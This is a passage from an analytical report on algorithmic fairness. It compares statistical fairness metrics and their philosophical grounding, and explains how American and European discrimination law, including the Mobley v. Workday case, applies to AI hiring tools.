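F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Suppose effort means years of education. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian condition, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. Under the luck egalitarian condition, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the most educated of their sex. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

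Formal equality corresponds to leaving the protected characteristic out of the model, so comparing group rates does not test it. Heidari and colleagues fit the group metrics to the other two ideals by defining a person's benefit as what they get minus what they deserve. Different definitions of what people get and deserve produce different metrics.

| Metric | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Ideal |
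|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome (qualified or not) | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | An error or no error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

Some of these assumptions are hard to accept. Demographic parity treats all applicants as equally deserving, which may suit admission to an introductory course better than lending, where some applicants cannot repay. Equal accuracy counts an undeserved pay rise and an undeserved pay cut as the same kind of error.

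Equalized odds assumes that all qualified people are equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that the records of who is qualified may reflect past injustice, so calling the measure "Rawlsian" is generous. Rawls's ideal also concerns how people come to be qualified. If bad schools kept talented applicants from qualifying, a tool could satisfy equalized odds while the selection process as a whole violated that ideal.

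Predictive parity has the weakest link to its ideal of fairness. Heidari and colleagues describe an online course in which the link makes sense. Software predicts from students' study habits whether they would pass an oral exam, and students use the prediction to decide when to take it, because anyone who fails must wait a year to retake it. These students value the prediction only because it helps them pass, whereas a job applicant wants the invitation, which is the tool's decision.

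The mapping also treats "selected" and "rejected" as the only two ranks in each group. In the earlier example, the tool selected 50% of group A and 32% of group B. If it selects from the top of a ranking, it accepts the person 40% of the way down A's list and rejects the person at the same place on B's. The luck egalitarian condition compares those two people, but predictive parity does not.

### Two assumptions about the data

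All the metrics that use true outcomes depend on how well the records describe people. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision should be based on from the measurements used in their place. For instance, a college may want students with perseverance but have only a survey score. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so anyone who calls a tool fair is assuming something about it.

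One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate enough to compare people's real qualities. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a tool that makes similar decisions about people with similar measurements also makes similar decisions about people whose real qualities are similar. The assumption therefore supports individual fairness. It also supports equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, which all rely on recorded outcomes.

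The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in their real qualities, so large measured differences must be distortions. This supports demographic parity. As evidence of distortion, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African American students. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the assumption to arrest records, which can differ between two groups that reoffend equally often.

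An auditor can reach opposite verdicts depending on which assumption they choose. In the worked example, the records showed 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B, and a tool that satisfied equalized odds selected 500 people from A and 320 from B. If the records are right, selecting another 180 people from B would add at least 140 unqualified people, because the tool has already selected all but 40 of B's qualified people. But if B really has 500 qualified people and the records missed 300 of them, the tool selects 180 fewer people from B than from A even though the groups are equally qualified.

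"We're all equal" also has a moral version, in which the groups do differ today but for reasons outside their members' control, so the decision-maker should ignore the difference. Friedler and colleagues treat the two versions together because the mathematics is the same. An auditor should distinguish them, since a study of test questions could refute the factual version but not the moral one. The practical consequences differ too. A borrower who is poor because of past injustice may still be unable to repay a loan, which could leave them worse off.

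The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. Friedler and colleagues point out that distorted measurement can exaggerate a real difference. In that case, demographic parity overcorrects, while metrics that rely on accurate records leave the distortion in place.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a fair prediction algorithm can fail most group metrics, even with perfect records. He takes an algorithm that is plainly fair and checks which metrics it fails. Any metric it fails is not necessary for fairness.

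In the example, each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm uses this probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and the label is neither a proxy for the room nor a result of it. No other algorithm could be expected to predict better.

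Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
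| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a score of x means a probability of x in either room. The algorithm treats both rooms the same way, but its errors differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains close ones.

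Hedden anticipates the objection that handing out coins at random removes every source of injustice. In a second version, the algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, from features that people may have acquired through an unjust history. If someone divides these people between two rooms at random, the algorithm can still violate the same ten criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

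Hedden's coin example alone does little to support calibration, because calibration holds in it only by his stipulation that the labels are accurate. His argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 meant a different probability for each group, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

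Hedden also describes a case in which calibration requires using group membership. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A have a probability of 0.1 and those in room B have a probability of 0.3, so only scores based on the room are calibrated. He is inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership, which would be a bold choice if the groups were races.

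### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the argument for calibration because people belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for some of those groups will not be calibrated for others.

Suppose 200 applicants score 0.5, with 50 in each combination of sex and age group. The qualified applicants are 15 of the older women, 35 of the younger women, 35 of the older men and 15 of the younger men. Half of each sex and half of each age group are qualified, so the score is calibrated by sex and, separately, by age. But only 30% of the older women are qualified, so an employer who knows both characteristics cannot read an older woman's score as a 50% chance that she is qualified.

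Checking more groups does not remove the problem. Hu points out that for any imperfect tool, someone can define a group of only the people it gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. This is a version of the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory about which of a person's many groups should determine their individual probability.

One answer is to require calibration only for socially significant groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a similar restriction to Benjamin Eva, although he defends a different criterion, that each group's average score should track its base rate. An auditor has to limit the groups in some way like this. But the case for calibration then depends on why these groups matter rather than on the claim that the score means the same thing for each individual.

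Other critics doubt that an example about coins can settle what fairness requires for people. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the reply "People are not coins" accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. An important difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own probability, whereas a hiring tool estimates an applicant's prospects from other people who resemble them in the data.

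Someone who would repay a loan but lives in a poor neighbourhood may lack the features that would show a lender they are reliable. David Gray Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, calls this "evidentiary unfairness", and it can occur even when a score is perfectly calibrated. The error rates in Hedden's rooms also depend on how well the algorithm can predict each person's outcome, but chance put the harder cases in room B. If poverty or discrimination makes one group harder to assess, its members have a complaint that the people in room B do not.

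### Hellman's case for error rates

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that calibration and predictive parity mainly concern what to believe, such as how likely a person is to reoffend. Fairness usually concerns action, and deciding how to act also requires weighing the consequences of mistakes. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal.

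Courts weigh mistakes in a similar way. A juror who is 75% sure that a man committed an assault should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly ordering someone to pay damages. Courts would treat the two groups unequally if they required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black defendants. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which suggests that wrongly labelling a Black defendant as higher risk was treated as less serious than wrongly labelling a white defendant that way.

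Hellman acknowledges that this appearance can mislead. Two groups judged by the same rule will have different ratios if the evidence against their members differs. In Hedden's rooms, for example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

An auditor who finds such a gap can investigate two possible problems. The data may be wrong, for instance because they record arrests rather than crimes. Or the data may be accurate, but the tool may be "compounding injustice", Hellman's term for using the effects of a past wrong as a reason to treat its victim worse. For example, if prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately, but it harms them further because of what someone else did to them.

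Hedden and Hellman reach different conclusions, but both accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and neither thinks they prove it. Some philosophers give errors more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Babic and Johnson King (2025) understand fairness as caring equally about each group, and treat a ratio of false positives to false negatives that differs between groups as prima facie evidence that someone doesn't care equally.

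The main disagreement is about calibration. Hedden considers it necessary for fairness, while Hellman considers it poorly suited to measuring fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues against Hedden that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

If unequal error rates are only evidence of unfairness, rather than unfair in themselves, failing equalized odds should lead the auditor to investigate the causes. That fits poorly with the criterion audit described earlier, in which the auditor marks each requirement as met or unmet. An audit could instead require the company to explain any gap in error rates above a set size and have the auditor judge the explanation, which would give the auditor more discretion.

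### Levelling down

A company can often reach parity by treating the better-off group worse. In the first example in this report, an employer invited 160 of 200 qualified men and 140 of 200 qualified women. It could achieve equal opportunity by inviting 20 more qualified women or by rejecting 20 more qualified men. Both options close the gap, but the second helps no woman unless the employer gives the men's places to women. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raised it against fairness methods for machine learning in 2023.

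The objection is strongest when people are not competing for a fixed number of places. An example is a comparison of three hypothetical cancer detection tools by the share of cancers each finds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 90% | 80% |
| Current tool, made worse for group A | 80% | 80% |
| New tool | 96% | 85% |

Only the second tool satisfies equal opportunity, though it misses more cancers in group A and finds no more in group B. The new tool is better for everyone, even though the gap grows from 10 points to 11.

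Heidari and colleagues describe an alternative, max-min, that some egalitarians prefer. It resembles Rawls's difference principle in permitting inequality when that makes the worst-off group better off, and it would favour the new tool. A regulator could instead set a minimum standard. If every tool had to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, only the new tool would pass.

Both alternatives have drawbacks. An auditor applying max-min must know which other tools the company could have used, whereas checking parity requires only results from the tool in use. A minimum standard requires someone to set the level, and it permits any gap between groups once all of them are above it. Gaps also matter more when people compete, because an applicant's chance of a job depends on how others fare. Even making predictions worse for one group may do some good if it gives the company a reason to improve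 them for the other. Hardt and colleagues saw this advantage in equalized odds.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose a standard that avoids some of these problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. By this standard, the current cancer tool is unfair if the new one is available, but the standard doesn't recommend making the current tool worse. Auditors must judge which compromises are unreasonable, however, and they could disagree.

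Fairness can also be measured by how decisions affect people's lives. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical criteria and welfare are separate in theory, but that equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness under certain conditions. Envy-freeness is an idea from economics that roughly means nobody would prefer someone else's treatment to their own.

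A measure based on welfare must specify whose welfare counts. Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to judge criminal justice tools by their effect on a racial minority as a whole, including people the tools protect from crime. Hellman replies that benefits to other members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to the members the tools score. She compares this to an exam that wrongly gives low grades to well-prepared men. Less skilled men who never took the exam might face less competition for jobs, but this would not make it fair to the men who took it.

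### The structural critique

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to judging fairness by isolated decisions. Green calls this approach "formal algorithmic fairness" and blames it for both the impossibility results and models that look fair while making oppression worse. Green instead proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which draws on theories of substantive equality from law and philosophy. The first step is to identify the inequality that a policy should reduce, and the next is to consider whether an algorithm would help.

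An auditor of COMPAS who assumes that a higher-risk label leads to detention must decide how to divide the mistakes between Black and white defendants. But as Hellman notes, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson has proposed that courts respond to high risk with support and opportunities. A false positive would then mean unneeded help instead of jail, so unequal false positive rates would matter much less, even though the base rates would still differ and the equations would still hold. This would be hard to put into practice because courts and legislatures would have to agree to it.

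Some structural critics also question the groups that auditors compare. Deleting the "sex" field leaves proxies for sex in the data, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann see a deeper problem. If a tool for hiring programmers favours mathematics graduates, and being steered towards mathematics is part of what being male means in a society, the tool is still using sex. On this view, an auditor who compares women and men "with the same qualifications" has already removed part of what makes their situations different. The argument depends on a contested theory of what sex and race are, but any auditor who adjusts for qualifications has to decide which differences to treat as legitimate.

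Networks and rankings have a different kind of structure, in which one person's result depends on everyone else's. Ferrara argues that systems optimised for accuracy or efficiency can concentrate visibility on well-connected people and push communities at the edge of a network further out. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes an online advertisement for careers in science and technology that reached more men than women, although the advertiser had asked for gender-neutral delivery. The researchers Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker thought this happened because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. An audit of the advertiser's own settings would have found nothing wrong. Ferrara proposes studying these interactions as well as using better statistical tests, so structural and statistical approaches need not conflict.

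Defenders of statistical criteria can accept much of the structural critique. Hedden argues that unfair consequences do not show that the algorithm itself is unfair, because the fault may lie in society or in how people act on its predictions. The best remedy may then be reparations, criminal justice reform or different risk thresholds for different groups, rather than a change to the predictions. Hedden and the structural critics could support the same reforms while disagreeing about whether to call the algorithm unfair.

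That disagreement still matters to an auditor because it affects who has to act. If the algorithm is fair and society is not, a company can pass its audit and leave the injustice to the government. Lazar and Stone reject this division of responsibility. They argue that people who endorse a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group, especially because of past injustice, reinforce that injustice. Their argument seems right where the company has a choice. An employer cannot reform schools, but it can decide how heavily its tool relies on grades. To decide well, it needs to know how many capable applicants from each group the grades exclude, which requires the error rates that structural critics consider too narrow.

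## What does discrimination law ask, and can a number answer it?

A hiring tool that relies heavily on school grades may reject more capable applicants from one group than from another. That disparity alone does not make the tool unlawful. American and European courts start from the disparity, then ask what purpose the tool serves and whether the employer could achieve it with less harm. An auditor can measure the disparity, but answering the other questions requires evidence about the job and a judgment about how much cost or lost accuracy an employer should accept to reduce the gap.

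### A disparate-impact claim, step by step

The main American law on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It forbids treating someone worse "because of" one of these characteristics. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. Congress wrote this kind of claim into the Act in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an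 opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on the law, describes how a claim now proceeds.

The person bringing the claim must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Unequal numbers in the workforce are not enough. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination from that difference and required the workers to identify the hiring practice that caused it.

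This matters when an AI tool is one stage among several. In the first example in this report, the impact ratio was 0.89 for the tool's invitations to interview but 0.70 for the employer's hires. Among the people invited, women were 0.78 times as likely as men to get a job. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the tool's stage, so a claim against the tool would be weaker than a claim against the interviews. If nobody can separate the parts of a process for analysis, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. That could help applicants assessed by a tool too opaque to analyze in parts.

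The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", usually by validating it. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978, an employer can show that test results correlate with important parts of job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the job, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. For example, the seller of a tool that scores CVs might compare hired applicants' scores with their later performance ratings. Here too, any prejudice in the ratings would carry over into the result.

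Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes this as an alternative that would meet the employer's business needs. The Office of Legal Counsel requires it to be "equally effective", a phrase it adds in brackets when paraphrasing the statute. Suppose an employer could replace grades with a work-sample test that halves the disparity but predicts performance slightly less well. The test might well meet the employer's needs, but it would not be equally effective. Such cases will be common with AI, because developers can generate many versions of a model and compare them.

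The justification a court or regulator expects also depends on the field. Watkins and Chen (2024) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that an employer may only need to connect a requirement with its goals. In lending, regulators may ask a bank to show that it chose the least discriminatory of the models that provide enough value. In a disability case, a company may argue that no reasonable accommodation would remove the disparity.

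### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

The four-fifths rule is only an aid in the first stage of this process. The agencies that issued the 1978 guidelines called it a "rule of thumb" and not a legal definition. They wanted a quick way to pick out serious cases when the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year.

Watkins and Chen trace the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972 and could find no official reason for choosing 80%. According to one account of the meeting where the California rule took shape, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test, but they knew that the staff enforcing the guidance could not run one.

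Raghavan and Kim show that the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size. Two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10 of each, both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. If the firm with fewer applicants had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. On a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten with the larger applicant pool and about six times in ten with the smaller one.

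Courts therefore give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which measure how easily chance could explain a gap. These tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants they will pick up gaps that few people would care about. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 47% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 trials. AI tools often screen applicants in numbers like these. Some courts also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice, which is the question the four-fifths rule was meant to settle.

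A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Several courts have declined to find disparate impact when the ratio was low but the sample was small, and others have let claims proceed when the ratio was high. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which concerned hair drug tests for police officers, nearly all officers of every race passed, so the impact ratio was close to 1. The court still let the claim continue because Black officers failed significantly more often than white officers.

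Someone must also decide whom to compare. Watkins and Chen give the example of firefighters in Brooklyn. An auditor could compare the share of women among them with the share of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Courts have rejected claims that used too broad a population. The 1978 guidelines recognised a related problem, which is that an employer's recruiting and reputation affect who applies. An employer that works hard to attract women may get more applications from women who do not meet the requirements, which lowers its selection rate for women. An employer with a bad reputation may get applications only from the most determined people.

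Computer scientists have nonetheless turned the rule into a metric called "disparate impact", and popular fairness toolkits compute it. Watkins and Chen object that this confuses one early piece of evidence with the whole legal analysis. The metric also applies an employment rule in fields that never adopted it. Federal fair lending regulations, for example, do not use the rule to define disparate impact. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.75 should report it as a ratio of 0.75, not as disparate impact.

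### When correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

In the United States, a company that adjusts its decisions to remove a disparity can face a claim of disparate treatment. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide whom to consider for promotion, and white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who would have been considered. An employer could take such a step only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the city did not.

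The separate cut-offs described earlier let a lender satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity, but the law restricts them more directly in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. If an audit finds that an American employer's hiring tool fails equal opportunity, the employer could therefore break the law by using separate cut-offs, the simplest mathematical remedy, to correct it.

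Changing the tool for everyone is safer. The employer might drop a feature that contributes little to accuracy but much of the disparity, then use the new version for all applicants. In *Ricci* the Supreme Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. But the Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who compares ten models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap may be acting unlawfully, even though the disparate-impact rules encourage that search. An employer can reduce the risk by recording its other reasons for the choice, such as better prediction of job performance.

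### The dispute over disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on how to assess adverse impact in hiring software. That guidance had warned employers not to rely on the four-fifths rule in place of a significance test. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, arguing that the underlying statute covers only intentional discrimination. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the main federal regulation on credit discrimination, proposed to remove disparate-impact liability from it.

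The EEOC's chair then asked whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the agency applied them. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so if a disparity is enough to put employers at risk, they will protect themselves by balancing their workforces by race. The Office reasoned that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not push employers into doing it either. The Office read the statute narrowly to avoid striking it down. Under that reading, disparate impact is a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and an employer is liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest that it discriminated intentionally.

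The opinion sets three limits to keep liability that narrow.

| Stage of the claim | What the opinion requires |
|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused it |
| Business necessity | The employer need show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The applicant must prove that another practice would work equally well, taking cost into account |

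The opinion treats aptitude tests, criminal background checks and high school graduation requirements as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. It also rejects the 1978 guidelines on validation, which list 34 items of documentation as essential when an employer relies on a correlation with job performance. For an AI hiring tool, these changes would matter more than any choice of metric. An impact ratio of 0.5 would rarely lead to liability if the seller could plausibly explain how the scores relate to the job.

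The worry about quotas has support in earlier cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims about housing but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The attempt to fit *Griggs* into the new reading is less convincing. The Court in *Griggs* said that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", and it ruled for the workers despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of discriminatory intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Court did not give that reason for its ruling, though it may be a fair reading of the history.

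The opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or bind a court. Individuals can still sue under Title VII, and a judge may reject the opinion's reading of it. The opinion does not address age discrimination claims, because the Constitution treats age classifications much less strictly than racial ones. It also allows statistics to help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. So an employer still has reasons to measure disparities, even if the EEOC no longer pursues them.

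The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in September 2026, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress. The states agree with the Justice Department that disparate-impact claims can expose hidden intentional discrimination, but they disagree that this is the only purpose of such claims. They say the law also removes unjustified barriers that nobody intended. Their guidance does not bind courts either, but these attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, enforce state civil rights laws. A company that sells one hiring tool across the country therefore has to plan for both views.

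### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and alleges that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

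In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), held that a software company can be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use it, because employers cannot escape the law by handing their hiring to someone else. She also found that Mobley had alleged each part of a disparate-impact claim. The practice was screening by Workday's algorithms, and the disparity was shown by his complete lack of success across many industries and by allegations of biased training data. The speed and hour of the rejections suggested that software, not a recruiter, was the cause. At this stage, she found only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

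Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The dispute over disparate impact matters for AI because a model can learn a harmful pattern from old records without anyone wanting it to. If the law covered only cases of probable intent, most people harmed this way would have no claim.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California law to proceed. She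 reasoned that state law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

The most important ruling for auditors may be from May 2026, when another judge, Laurel Beeler, refused the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. She refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that the results stayed protected even though Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. They write for a law firm that defends employers, and they advise companies to have lawyers direct bias testing to get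 the same protection. The advice makes sense for the companies, but it also means that a company can tell the public that it audits its tools while keeping the results from the people who say those tools harmed them.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any feature scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

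Workday also points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But the people who joined the case did so because employers had turned them down, so their accounts cannot show whether applicants in general fared worse where the features were on. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, since nobody can compute a selection rate for people over 40 without knowing which applicants are over 40. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

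### The European tests

The European Union's discrimination rules are in several directives, which cover different characteristics and areas of life but use nearly the same definitions. To show direct discrimination, a claimant compares their treatment with how the organisation treats, or would treat, someone else in a comparable situation. The organisation can defend direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job, though the rules on age are looser. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the organisation shows that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary (the proportionality test).

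A case from Bulgaria shows how the test works. An electricity company, CHEZ, had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them. Elsewhere it put them at about head height. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that this aim was legitimate and told the Bulgarian court to examine whether high meters helped to prevent tampering and whether a less harmful method would work as well. Even if no such method existed, the practice could be unlawful if its harm, which included marking a whole district as suspect, was out of proportion to the aim. If ethnic stereotypes had led the company to choose that district, the practice would be direct discrimination.

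This differs from Title VII in two ways that matter for AI. First, an American applicant must identify a less discriminatory alternative, whereas a European employer must show that its practice is necessary, including that a less harmful one would not work. The employer is usually better able to do this because it has the model and the data. Second, a European court can rule against a practice that harms the affected group too much, even if there is no workable alternative.

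European law also helps claimants who cannot see inside a system. If they establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the organisation must disprove it. In 1989 the Court of Justice applied this idea to Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer whose employees could not tell how its pay system set their wages. Women earned less than men on average, and the Court held that the employer had to prove the system was not the cause. The same reasoning would suit a hiring tool that nobody outside the company can inspect.

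### Why three scholars think fairness can't be automated

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no metric can replace these tests, because European judges adapt them to each case. Judges decide which groups to compare, which disadvantages count, how large a gap must be and what evidence to accept. The Court of Justice has used phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" without specifying a number.

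A British case from 1999 concerned a rule that employees could complain of unfair dismissal only if they had worked for the same employer for two years. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court of Justice thought that the difference did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. An auditor using impact ratios would get 0.89 and see no problem. If the same auditor compared the people the rule excluded, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, they would find women 38% more likely to be excluded. The directives don't specify which of these calculations to use or for how many years to repeat it.

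Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it lets courts respond to kinds of disadvantage that lawmakers did not foresee. A developer who builds a fixed threshold into software takes that decision away from the courts. But the flexibility also leaves companies uncertain, since a company choosing a model this month cannot wait years for a court to decide which gap was too large. A fixed number probably would not remove that uncertainty, because the American four-fifths rule gave companies a target without protecting them from claims. The paper's title also goes further than its argument, since Wachter and colleagues want to automate the measurement of disparities and leave people to decide what the measurements mean.

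### Conditional demographic disparity

For that purpose they propose a metric called conditional demographic disparity, which they chose because it resembles the comparisons European judges prefer. The auditor first compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones. If women make up a larger share of the rejected than of the successful, there is a disparity, which is equivalent to women having a lower selection rate than men. The auditor then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some respect that might explain the gap.

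Suppose an employer invites 60% of applicants for technical jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, whatever their sex.

| | Technical jobs | Office jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 240 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 260 of 500 |
| Women invited | 60 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 140 of 500 |
| Women's share of people invited | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Women's share of people rejected | 20% | 80% | 60% |

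Across all jobs, women are 60% of the people rejected and 35% of the people invited, a disparity of 25 percentage points. Within each type of job, the disparity is zero. The overall disparity arises because women mostly applied for the jobs that were harder to get.

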